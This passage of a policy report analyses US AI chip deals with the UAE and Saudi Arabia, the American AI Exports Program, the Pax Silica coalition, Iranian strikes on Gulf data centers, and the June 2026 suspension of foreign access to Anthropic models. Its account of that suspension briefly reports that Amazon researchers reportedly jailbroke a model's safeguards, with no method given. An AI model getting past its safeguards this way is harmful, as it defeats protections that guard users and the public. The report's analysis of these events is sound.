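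The Commerce Department waited until the UAE had made concrete plans to invest several billion dollars before issuing its first licenses, which covered Nvidia chips worth a matching sum, none of them for G42.

The requirement to match investment costs the UAE less than the amount it invests, because the UAE owns what it buys. If it puts $10 billion into American data centers that earn 6% a year when it could have earned 8% elsewhere, the requirement costs it $200 million a year, on top of the price of the chips. If the American data centers earn more than the alternative, the requirement costs nothing.

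In November 2025, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington and raised Saudi Arabia's investment pledge to almost $1 trillion. The two governments signed an AI memorandum on November 18. The next day, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

Those 35,000 chips were few compared with the companies' plans. A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that each gigawatt requires roughly 500,000 chips. On that basis, 35,000 chips would fill 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year. Humain's projects with AMD, Cisco, Nvidia and Luma AI, as listed in Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington*, add up to 3.5 gigawatts. In the Arab Gulf States Institute's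 analysis *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation*, Mogielnicki asked whether Washington had kept the number low to preserve its leverage.

Chip deliveries were slow. Humain received some chips in December 2025, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The UAE's ambassador confirmed a first batch only in May 2026, a year after the campus announcement, and gave no number. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that by December 2026 G42's data center company had finished two buildings with 200 megawatts of capacity and was preparing to bring them into service. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* had forecast 500 megawatts for the year.

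### Who owns the chips and who may use them

The 2025 announcement reserved the campus's compute for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon) and approved cloud providers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE. G42 would get its one-fifth share, so the UAE would host other companies' computers more than it would run its own.

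Hosting brings in some money. If the finished campus ran at full power all year and paid five cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity bill would be about $2.2 billion, or 0.4% of the UAE's GDP, although much of that would cover the cost of generating the power. As a share of GDP, the bill would be more than ten times what Britain's companies earn from F-35 contracts, but well below the 1.5% that the IMF expects AI to add in Europe in its low case.

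Using the compute may be worth more. Larry Ellison, the chairman of G42's partner Oracle, has said that the first gigawatt will be enough to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If he is right, the other four gigawatts can serve customers abroad. In its announcement, the Commerce Department noted that nearly half of the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE.

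The November 2025 approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which the Commerce Department did not publish. The Middle East Institute's memo favors the sales but calls these requirements vague and asks for a public version. Saad writes in *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (Responsible Statecraft, 2026) that G42 and Humain also had to phase out hardware from the Chinese company Huawei. G42 is testing a system that tracks every workload on its chips and lets American officials check who is using them.

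In July 2026 the Commerce Department replaced much of this with a more generous arrangement, moving the UAE into an export category that includes long-standing NATO allies. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies and eight named American companies bring in advanced chips without a license. It gives G42 and its subsidiary Core42 the same right until April 6, 2027. They must become American companies by then or apply again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors," so the UAE may sell most of its leading AI company to keep it supplied with chips.

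Turkey lost its F-35 work after a dispute with Washington, and the UAE could lose its supply of new chips in the same way. Chips already in the country would keep working, but American companies would own most of them and would have to follow American orders. The UAE would securely control only the chips owned by its government or G42.

### American defense commitments

The strongest American promise in the Gulf went to Qatar. In September 2025 Israel attacked Hamas leaders in Qatar's capital, Doha, and later that month Trump signed an executive order to reassure Qatar. The order commits the United States to treat any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or "critical infrastructure" as a threat to its own peace and security, and to respond with military force if necessary. Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump’s Order Pledging to Defend Qatar’s Security* compares this wording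 to the commitments in American treaties with NATO, Japan and South Korea. But Congress had no formal part in the order, and CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* notes that the next president could easily reverse it.

Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Defense Agreement with the United States on November 18, 2025, the same day as the AI memorandum. It also became a major non-NATO ally, a status that helps with arms purchases but carries no promise of defense. Trump approved future F-35 deliveries and the sale of nearly 300 tanks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) credits the agreement with strengthening deterrence and securing Saudi money to offset American costs, but mentions no duty to defend the kingdom. CFR's *US Saudi ties deepen* notes that Saudi Arabia had signed a mutual defense pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan two months earlier.

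| State | American commitment | What the United States undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Executive order, 2025 | To respond to an armed attack, with force if necessary |
| Saudi Arabia | Strategic Defense Agreement, 2025 | Closer defense cooperation, in the White House's summary |
| UAE | Major Defense Partner status, 2024 | Closer military cooperation and defense trade |
| Bahrain | Executive agreement, 2023 | To consult if Bahrain faces external aggression |

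No published document offers an exchange of chips for protection, in either direction. The White House listed the Saudi defense agreement and the AI memorandum on one fact sheet without saying that either was given in return for the other. A later joint statement on AI, printed in Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement*, covers the supply of chips and mentions deepening "shared security commitments," but does not define them.

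The July 2026 rule comes closest to linking chips to protection. In it, the Commerce Department justifies easing the chip controls partly by citing the UAE's military partnership, specifically its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The rule does not commit the United States to defend the UAE in return for anything.

The idea that Gulf governments invested in American AI to secure American protection is an inference, and Just Security's article on the chip deals calls it speculation. The motive is plausible for states that expect their oil to matter less. But if chips and protection were part of one trade, the same state should have done best on both. Qatar got the firmest guarantee but was not among the recipients of the November chip approvals, while the UAE got the best chip terms without a comparable guarantee. The Israeli strike on Qatar was also an obvious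 separate cause of the order guaranteeing Qatar's security.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia already had American military support but still asked for compute, and the United States agreed to supply it. Whether or not the Gulf states' investment was in exchange for that compute, neither side seems to have thought that more defense cooperation would be enough.

### Iranian attacks on data centers

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Before dawn on March 1, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE, starting fires and cutting off banking apps. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that a drone also damaged a third site, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby.

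Amazon divides its UAE operation into three zones so that a fire or power cut in one doesn't stop the others. The strikes disabled two of the three at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, and the backup plans of customers who relied on the zones failed. In April Amazon lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took its whole operation there offline. Iran fired on Bahrain again in July after a ceasefire collapsed, and claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site there (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Just Security also reports missile hits on Amazon's data centers that month.

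Six months after the first strikes, Amazon admitted that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or in one of its UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Most customers had moved elsewhere in time, many of them using backups.

Data centers gave Iran another target in the Gulf, one whose loss does great harm to the host country, but it would be too strong to say that they brought the war there. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) recounts that Iran also attacked refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions. Iran would have had reason to attack countries with American bases even if they had no AI industry. Amazon also opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, well before the chip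 deals.

The AI deals added more such targets. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Iran's Revolutionary Guards also published a list of technology targets. Saad notes that G42 was one of only two non-American companies on the list, and argues that it was included because it chose the American side.

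Saad also argues that Washington made the buildings legitimate targets in Iran's eyes, because the American military used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to help identify targets in Iran. Amazon's cloud covers many countries, so this does not show that any of the work took place in the Gulf, though Iran may not have cared where it took place.

### The revised Abu Dhabi plan

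In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing six people familiar with the plans, that the UAE was quietly redesigning the 5-gigawatt project (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of the six said the UAE would now probably build a network of data centers around the country instead of one campus. The first phase would continue at its original site, with better protection. Two confirmed that this site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

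Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The redesign also included missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish what this would cost or how close the plan was to final. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

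Spreading out the data centers prevents a single attack from destroying them all, but it also gives air defenses more places to cover. It probably makes the project less useful for building frontier models, because training a large model is easier when the chips are close together. Answering customers' requests doesn't require the chips to be so close, so a dispersed network would push the UAE further toward hosting AI and away from building it.

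The war has also weakened the business case. Just Security's article uses a data center cost model that two of its writers built. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States. In the model, if the war adds a six-month delay, raises construction costs excluding computing equipment by 10%, and requires war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost each year, building in the UAE earns less than building in the United States. For the $30 billion first phase, the insurance alone would cost $150 million a year.

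Hosting compute therefore gave the UAE more to defend. A guarantee that was adequate for a country with oil terminals and airports now has to cover data centers too, and a drone can do lasting damage to a data center without destroying it. American ownership of the chips may give Washington a stronger reason to defend them, but it also gives Iran a stronger reason to attack them. American forces and a promise to consult did not protect Amazon's data centers in Bahrain.

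### Defenders and critics

Defenders of the deals first cite competition with China. Sacks said that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East" and that President Biden's limits on chip exports had pushed Gulf states toward Chinese suppliers. Mohammed Soliman, who wrote the Middle East Institute's memo, argues that the country with the most compute will lead in AI and that the United States needs partners abroad to stay ahead.

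The shortage of US sites where residents would accept data centers strengthens this argument. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. Gulf governments are offering land and power to companies that may have trouble finding enough of either in the United States.

Some American officials told Bloomberg in 2025 that they doubted the United States was getting enough in return, after the planned number of chips had risen from about 100,000 a year to as many as 500,000. Just Security similarly criticizes the July 2026 rule, noting that the UAE made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. It also warns that Chinese users could reach American chips remotely through Emirati data centers, because the limits on such access were conditions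 of export licenses that no longer apply.

The last warning is partly justified, but the rule is stricter than it first appears. Emirati companies that are not on the approved list still need licenses, American restrictions on dangerous uses and users remain, and G42's approval will lapse in less than nine months unless the company changes its ownership or wins a new approval. G42's own tracking system could help, but it is voluntary, so a supplier has less recourse if it fails than if a customer breaks the terms of a license.

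Critics also point to a deal that preceded the November 2025 approvals. Just Security reports that Sheikh Tahnoon had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing makes the arrangement easier for a later administration to attack, even though it does not prove that the purchase influenced the approvals. This matters to a state that is building its economy around the arrangement.

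### What the deals asked the states to give up

The UAE mainly gave up Chinese AI technology. According to Reuters, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. The loss was limited, because in 2025 Huawei was offering Gulf customers only a few thousand older-generation chips, plus remote access to better systems in China. The UAE can no longer play American and Chinese suppliers against each other, but it has kept some options open. Its ambassador said of American technology, "We are not hedging," yet the Emirati fund MGX has been increasing its investment in a Paris data center built around the French AI company Mistral.

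The published terms do not require the UAE or Saudi Arabia to stop building frontier AI. According to Just Security, the kind of chips they sought could let G42 and Humain train their own frontier models. Both countries have recently emphasized applying AI more than training it, but that is a commercial choice they can reverse.

The Gulf deals set an awkward precedent for offering protection in return for restraint, because the UAE obtained advanced chips, income from hosting compute and closer military ties without promising to limit its AI development. A government that Washington asked to renounce frontier AI could reasonably demand the same compute and some further payment for agreeing. However, few governments can match the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge, and restraint might be the most valuable thing the others have to offer.

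## American AI export packages and the Pax Silica declaration

Washington negotiated with the Gulf states one at a time, but it has a more standardized, two-part offer for other countries. The American AI Exports Program promotes ready-made bundles of American AI to foreign buyers, and Pax Silica is an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Neither requires a country to stop building frontier AI. They still matter for a bargain over restraint, because a protector that wanted to compensate its allies with AI would probably start with the arrangements it already has.

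### What a package contains and who may sell it

President Trump ordered the creation of the exports program on July 23, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), justifies spreading American AI abroad as a way to strengthen relationships with allies and "secure our continued technological dominance." Under the order, groups of companies can propose full-stack export packages, which are bundled sales of AI chips, data centers, models and applications. Each proposal must name its target countries and explain who will build, own and operate the data centers.

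Detailed rules followed in April 2026, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). An American company has to lead each group. Companies from "countries of concern," a legal category that includes China, cannot join. The rules for everyone else depend on what they supply:

| Part of the package | Whose products normally qualify |
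|---|---|
| Chips, servers, cloud services and networking | At least 51% American content by value |
| AI models | Owners that are at least 51% American, with an exception for open-weight models |
| Data services, security and applications | Any company from outside the countries of concern |

In exceptional cases, the Commerce Department can let a foreign "national champion" supply the models or most of the hardware, but only in a package for the champion's home country. Under this exception, a South Korean company could provide the model in a package for South Korea but not in one for Vietnam. The exception for open-weight models is wider. A French open-weight model could go into a package for any market if an American company deployed and supported it, though the American company would probably collect most of the fees.

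Some allies could lose business under the hardware rule. If a package includes $10 billion of hardware, the 51% test leaves at most $4.9 billion for suppliers in all other countries combined, including the South Korean memory makers. The rule counts work done in the United States, so a group that falls short has a reason to move manufacturing there. The department can waive the test.

### Finance, diplomacy and sales so far

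Chosen packages get priority access to federal loans and loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. The secretary of state chairs the group that coordinates this support. American officials may also introduce the sellers to foreign governments and speed up reviews of their export licenses. But the International Trade Administration guarantees none of this. The selling companies are the direct beneficiaries, and the agency's list of benefits includes no promise to the buyer.

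Some of the help would reach buyers indirectly. For example, if a federal guarantee cut the interest rate on a $1 billion data center loan by two percentage points, the project would save $20 million a year. The savings could decide whether a poorer country builds the data center. They would matter much less to Japan or Germany, which can already borrow cheaply.

Companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The July statement did not name a buyer or report a sale. Under the timetable in the April rules, the department would have decided on the last applications by late September. The chip approvals for the UAE and Saudi Arabia came through separate negotiations, months before the program accepted its first proposal, so they are not evidence that the packages sell.

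Foreign demand may be a bigger obstacle than finance. IFP, a Washington think tank, advises companies to offer smaller projects where appropriate, citing a reportedly stalled one-gigawatt data center that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya. It also wants the program to favor packages that address buyers' concerns about sovereignty, for instance by putting the infrastructure in the buyer's country and using confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it. Confidential computing can prevent a foreign operator from reading a hospital's records, but the operator could still end the service.

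### The tiered rule that came before

The Biden administration had tried a very different approach. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan and Germany, could buy advanced chips with few limits. Most other countries faced caps on their purchases, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none.

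The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. It did not formally do so until November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the rule had "never been enforced."

The exports program is more favorable to countries in the old middle tier, because it aims to sell them more chips, while the Diffusion Rule would have capped their purchases. But the rule would have told countries in the top tier in advance how American controls applied to them, whereas under the exports program the United States decides package by package. A published rule is only modest protection, though, because the next administration can drop it.

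### What Pax Silica's members sign

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration when the initiative began in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that nine of them joined around a summit in Washington on June 25.

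The *Pax Silica Declaration* is not binding, and it uses noncommittal verbs. Signatories "recognize," "believe," "encourage" and "seek." They support reducing excessive dependencies, cooperating to protect sensitive technology, and acting together "as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. They come closest to promising supply when they say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" covering the full range of AI technology. The declaration does not define a trusted partner or provide any remedy if access ends.

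The Pax Silica declaration mentions national security cooperation but contains no commitment to defend anyone. It also lists frontier models among the technologies members should work on together, so signatories remain free to build them.

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on June 25. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), it says that international cooperation will contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty, and notes that it signed shortly after adopting its own sovereignty package, which includes a new chips law. It also signed during the American suspension of two Anthropic models, an unprecedented use of export controls according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The suspension did not deter the Commission, perhaps because the declaration is non-binding and gave it little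 to lose.

So far, members have received fairly small projects. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, mentions access to shared investment opportunities. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed the initiative, gave more specific examples in IANS's *AI security* (2026), including $50 million in aid to help Panama introduce an AI logistics platform, a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University, and an economic security zone in the Philippines. In August the State Department added a program to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Panama's $50 million is less than 0.1% of its annual GDP. Faster trade could be worth more, but mostly to countries that already make or buy the goods.

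A larger group of 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement in June, which ITIF describes as an effort to widen access to AI and encourage its use. Signatories also commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government that kept this commitment would give up some control over how companies use AI at home, in addition to depending on models that companies build elsewhere.

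### The draft letter

In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, launched a competing group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and promoted Chinese open-weight models. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, joined both WAICO and Pax Silica.

On August 14 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The article, carried in The Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, quotes the draft as calling signing the Pax Silica Declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment." Under the draft, which did not name China, signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own."

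The document was an undated draft. Reuters could not find out when the department would send it or whether the wording would change, and the department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents." It is still unclear whether the document was ever sent. *Pax Silica или WAICO* (Pax Silica or WAICO), from Азаттык Азия, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's Central Asian service, says only that Kazakhstan has reportedly been asked to choose.

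If the department did send the letter in that form, members would have to stay out of China's group or lose their place, while the United States would still only "endeavor" to give them access. The quoted passages would make it harder for a government to win better terms by threatening to turn to Beijing. They concern membership, however, and would not stop a country from using Chinese open-weight models.

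The exports program rewards the threat to buy Chinese technology instead. Under its rules, a proposal is generally stronger if American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. Kazakhstan fits that description well. A loyal ally that would never buy a Chinese system has a weaker claim on American help, and it would weaken its position further by promising not to build its own.

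### What the offer is worth as payment for restraint

An ally could gain a great deal from using the AI in a package, but most of that gain is user surplus, which a Japanese bank or a Dutch hospital can already get by buying American AI outside the program. If the ally would have bought the same models anyway, only the program's extra help, such as cheaper credit or a faster license, compensates it for restraint. For most rich allies, that help adds little.

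The packages offer more to companies in the supply chain. A Danish company could sell its medical software through an American-led group to hospitals in countries where it has no sales staff. This would resemble the F-35 partners' work, except that the Danish company could also sell the same software outside the program.

The order requires companies to state who will own the data center but does not prescribe an owner, so ownership is open to negotiation. Ownership matters to allies because a country that owns the building and the chips can run an open-weight model there after a dispute with Washington, while one with only a subscription to an American service has to start again with new equipment.

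Continued supply is the weakest part of the offer, as Singapore found in November 2026. The rule that abolished the old tiers also introduced a license requirement for advanced chips sent to Singapore and four other countries, because the Bureau of Industry and Security thought the risk of diversion was too high. Singapore had signed Pax Silica as a founding member less than a year earlier. American companies can still bring chips to their own data centers there without a license if they meet reporting requirements, so Singaporeans can still use American AI, but Singaporean companies now need a US license to obtain the chips themselves.

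The same rule limits what hosts can earn, because data centers in any country now need an American license to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. This requirement closes much of the gap that critics found in the UAE's July terms. An ally that accepted data centers as compensation would also be accepting American control over their sales to some customers.

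Suppliers withheld sensitive nuclear technology despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty's binding economic promise, so stronger wording alone would not make the supply of AI secure. An ally could seek a firmer commitment by contract, but an American company has to obey an export order even if that means breaking the contract.

### Should allies integrate or build together?

Leicht's advice to adopt AI quickly and leave frontier development to others favors accepting offers like these. Accepting them brings the best available models into ordinary businesses now. This works best for countries with something scarce to offer, such as Kazakhstan's minerals, because a country that only buys software has little to withhold if the terms get worse.

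Advocates of a parallel effort want middle powers to gain leverage together. These countries could pool their resources to build competitive models, as in the Uppsala memo, or settle for the cheaper option that Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose, a shared open-weight model somewhat behind the frontier. Either approach could reduce the damage from a cutoff.

A rough calculation shows when the cheaper version would be worth paying for. Suppose AI adds 1.5% to the EU's roughly $20 trillion GDP, and Europe loses all access to foreign models for three months. The loss is $75 billion. A model two years behind the frontier keeps about 78% of the time saved on routine tasks, so it would preserve roughly $58 billion. As insurance, the model is worth about $3 billion a year if the chance of such a cutoff is 5% a year, and nearly $12 billion if the chance is 20%.

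Three billion dollars is about 1% of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. It could pay for a respectable laboratory that follows the frontier, but not one that competes at it. These numbers support Leicht's doubts about a European frontier model but do not rule out the more modest project. They do not account for any discount Europe could negotiate by having an alternative, or for the possibility that a cutoff would last for years.

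They also assume that Europe would otherwise have no fallback. As long as good open-weight models are free, Europe can prepare for a cutoff mainly by owning enough chips to run them, and having its own model adds much less. The supply of these models is uncertain, though, because Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of China's leading models. If it does, the case for a shared model gets considerably stronger, even for countries that have otherwise integrated with the United States.

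Pax Silica leaves its members free to build models alone or together, so they do not have to choose between the two strategies. A promise of restraint could remove that freedom. An ally that made such a promise in exchange for an export package would have less protection against a cutoff than Pax Silica's members have now, unless the agreement exempted models that stay behind the frontier.

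## The June 2026 cutoff of foreign access to American AI models

On June 12, 2026, the American government cut off foreign users, including allies, from two of the most capable AI models on the market. It restored access 18 days later. An ally choosing whether to buy AI or build it has to judge what the cutoff means for that choice, and research on economic power offers a starting point.

### How dependence gives a supplier power

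In 1945, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country gains influence from trade because it can interrupt that trade. The more the other side gains, and the harder those gains are to replace, the more influence the country has. Hirschman had studied how Nazi Germany traded with its smaller neighbors. Germany bought so much of their farm produce, often at good prices, that they could not easily find other customers. In a column carried by interest.co.nz, Barry Eichengreen applies this analysis to President Trump, whose leverage comes from the large American market and the country's lead in high technology.

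The hospital in Osaka that pays $1,000 for AI work worth $10,000 to it would lose $9,000 of surplus in a cutoff if it had no other supplier. If a second supplier offered work worth $8,000 at the same price, the hospital would keep $7,000 of surplus and lose only $2,000. A supplier's power therefore depends on the gap between its product and the next best one. A large surplus makes access attractive to users, but it also means they lose more in a cutoff if they have no good substitute.

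Farrell and Newman (2019) extend this reasoning from pairs of trading partners to whole networks, in which a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (which they call the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect), but only if its domestic institutions can make the hub's owners obey. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could together cut countries off from the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet, by contrast, the United States could collect information but lacked the institutions to require companies to cut off another state.

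American companies run the hubs for frontier AI too, so the June order tested whether export law could supply the missing institution.

A state can use a chokepoint for denial, withholding something because it believes others should not have it, or for coercion, withholding it or threatening to until the other side gives something up. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the practice as exploiting a network position to gain a bargaining advantage, which fits coercion better than denial. An ally can end coercion by conceding, but it may have nothing to offer that would end denial.

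### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic first released its Mythos model in April to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) puts the number at 200 institutions in 15 countries. By June the company had two newer models. Mythos 5 was stronger for cybersecurity, and Fable 5 was a version for the general public, with safeguards to block dangerous uses.

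According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way to bypass, or "jailbreak," those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary, and about a day later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the requirement also covered transfers inside the United States and carried financial penalties.

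The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the jailbreak it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without one. Anthropic had no quick way to sort customers by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

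An official told Axios that the government first wanted to harden its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. That concern had some basis, since Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anonymous sources also described a fear that a group linked to China could reach Mythos through the jailbreak.

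Some observers suspected another motive. DW reported that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rasser thinks an outsider could reasonably see personal animosity in the June order, but he himself criticizes the lack of a standard procedure for checking claims like Amazon's.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American companies and agencies. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, with tighter usage limits for the first week.

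The last of those terms partly resembles Farrell and Newman's panopticon. Anthropic already kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to catch jailbreaks, and it had now also promised to report misuse to the American government. Nothing suggests that officials have used this to watch allies, but when an ally's ministry uses Fable, a company under American law holds the last 30 days of its data.

### Was the order legal?

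The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on "deemed export" rules, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Rasser cites an objection from a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that the software never leaves the country when someone abroad sends a question to a model on an American server. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, arguing that the directive went beyond every law that might authorize it. The government lifted the controls a week later.

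Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that export controls on software and data have historically worked much worse than controls on physical goods. People can copy software and pass it on, but a customer of a hosted model never has a copy, so the company can stop service at once. This kind of control may do little to stop a determined thief but still completely cut off a paying customer such as a hospital.

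The legal doubts are only modest comfort to an ally. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but obeyed it the same evening. Even if a court had ruled against the government, the ally would have been without the models until then. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' flagship products with little warning. Their foreign customers can therefore lose access just as suddenly.

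### How Britain, Canada and the EU responded

Britain had an unusually good claim to an exemption because its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office spent the weekend lobbying Washington for one, but a source told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of special treatment (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). A Trump administration official called an exemption for any country, even a G7 ally, "completely illogical" (New York Post, 2026, *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models*).

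These refusals came from unnamed people. In a statement quoted in Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*, a White House official neither confirmed nor denied that Washington had turned Britain down, saying only that the president's team was in open communication with allies and remained committed to addressing the security concerns.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, complained that another country's decision had left everyone in Britain without the world's most advanced AI, according to Ingham (2026) in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*. He treated this as a matter of sovereignty and wanted Britain to build more AI capability at home. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that he also connected the ban to defense, because armed forces now use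 the most capable models in drones, counter-drone systems, and cybersecurity.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder in public. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," he told reporters on June 14, according to Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He said the mistake would be to accept the situation and fail to "build out and diversify." Carney, who used to run two central banks, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, when many institutions had relied on the same flawed models.

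Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the directive took that access away within days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

At the G7 summit in Évian, officials from several countries talked to Lutnick about a scheme for "trusted partners," which might be countries or companies. Quartz (2026) reported that foreign governments were alarmed to find that Washington could decide alone who gets frontier AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios that abruptly cutting off foreign access to the best American models made the strategy behind the government's AI exports program irrelevant (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

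Allies had some alternatives. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Leicht calls Chinese open-weight models an attractive backup for some applications. He doubts that this worried Washington much, because no other country comes close to the United States in both data centers and chips. In Hirschman's terms, the substitutes reduced the loss without removing the supplier's power.

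### Access after the June order

When NATO leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, allied access to Mythos was still incomplete. Anthropic was working with the US government to extend it to 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios. Stanciuc reports that European governments had been clamoring for the model and that only a few countries, including Britain, had received early permission to evaluate it. Leaders were expected to say almost nothing about it officially at the summit. The alliance has procedures for sharing intelligence and planning for war, but a private company and the Commerce Department were deciding which members could use the best tool for finding vulnerabilities in their networks.

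Britain then lost part of its privileged position. In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the AI Security Institute for testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only Washington would get to review frontier models in future. Later that month, a report emerged that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

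As in June, Washington said it wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official was blunter with Politico: "Because they're American companies and this has been our policy."

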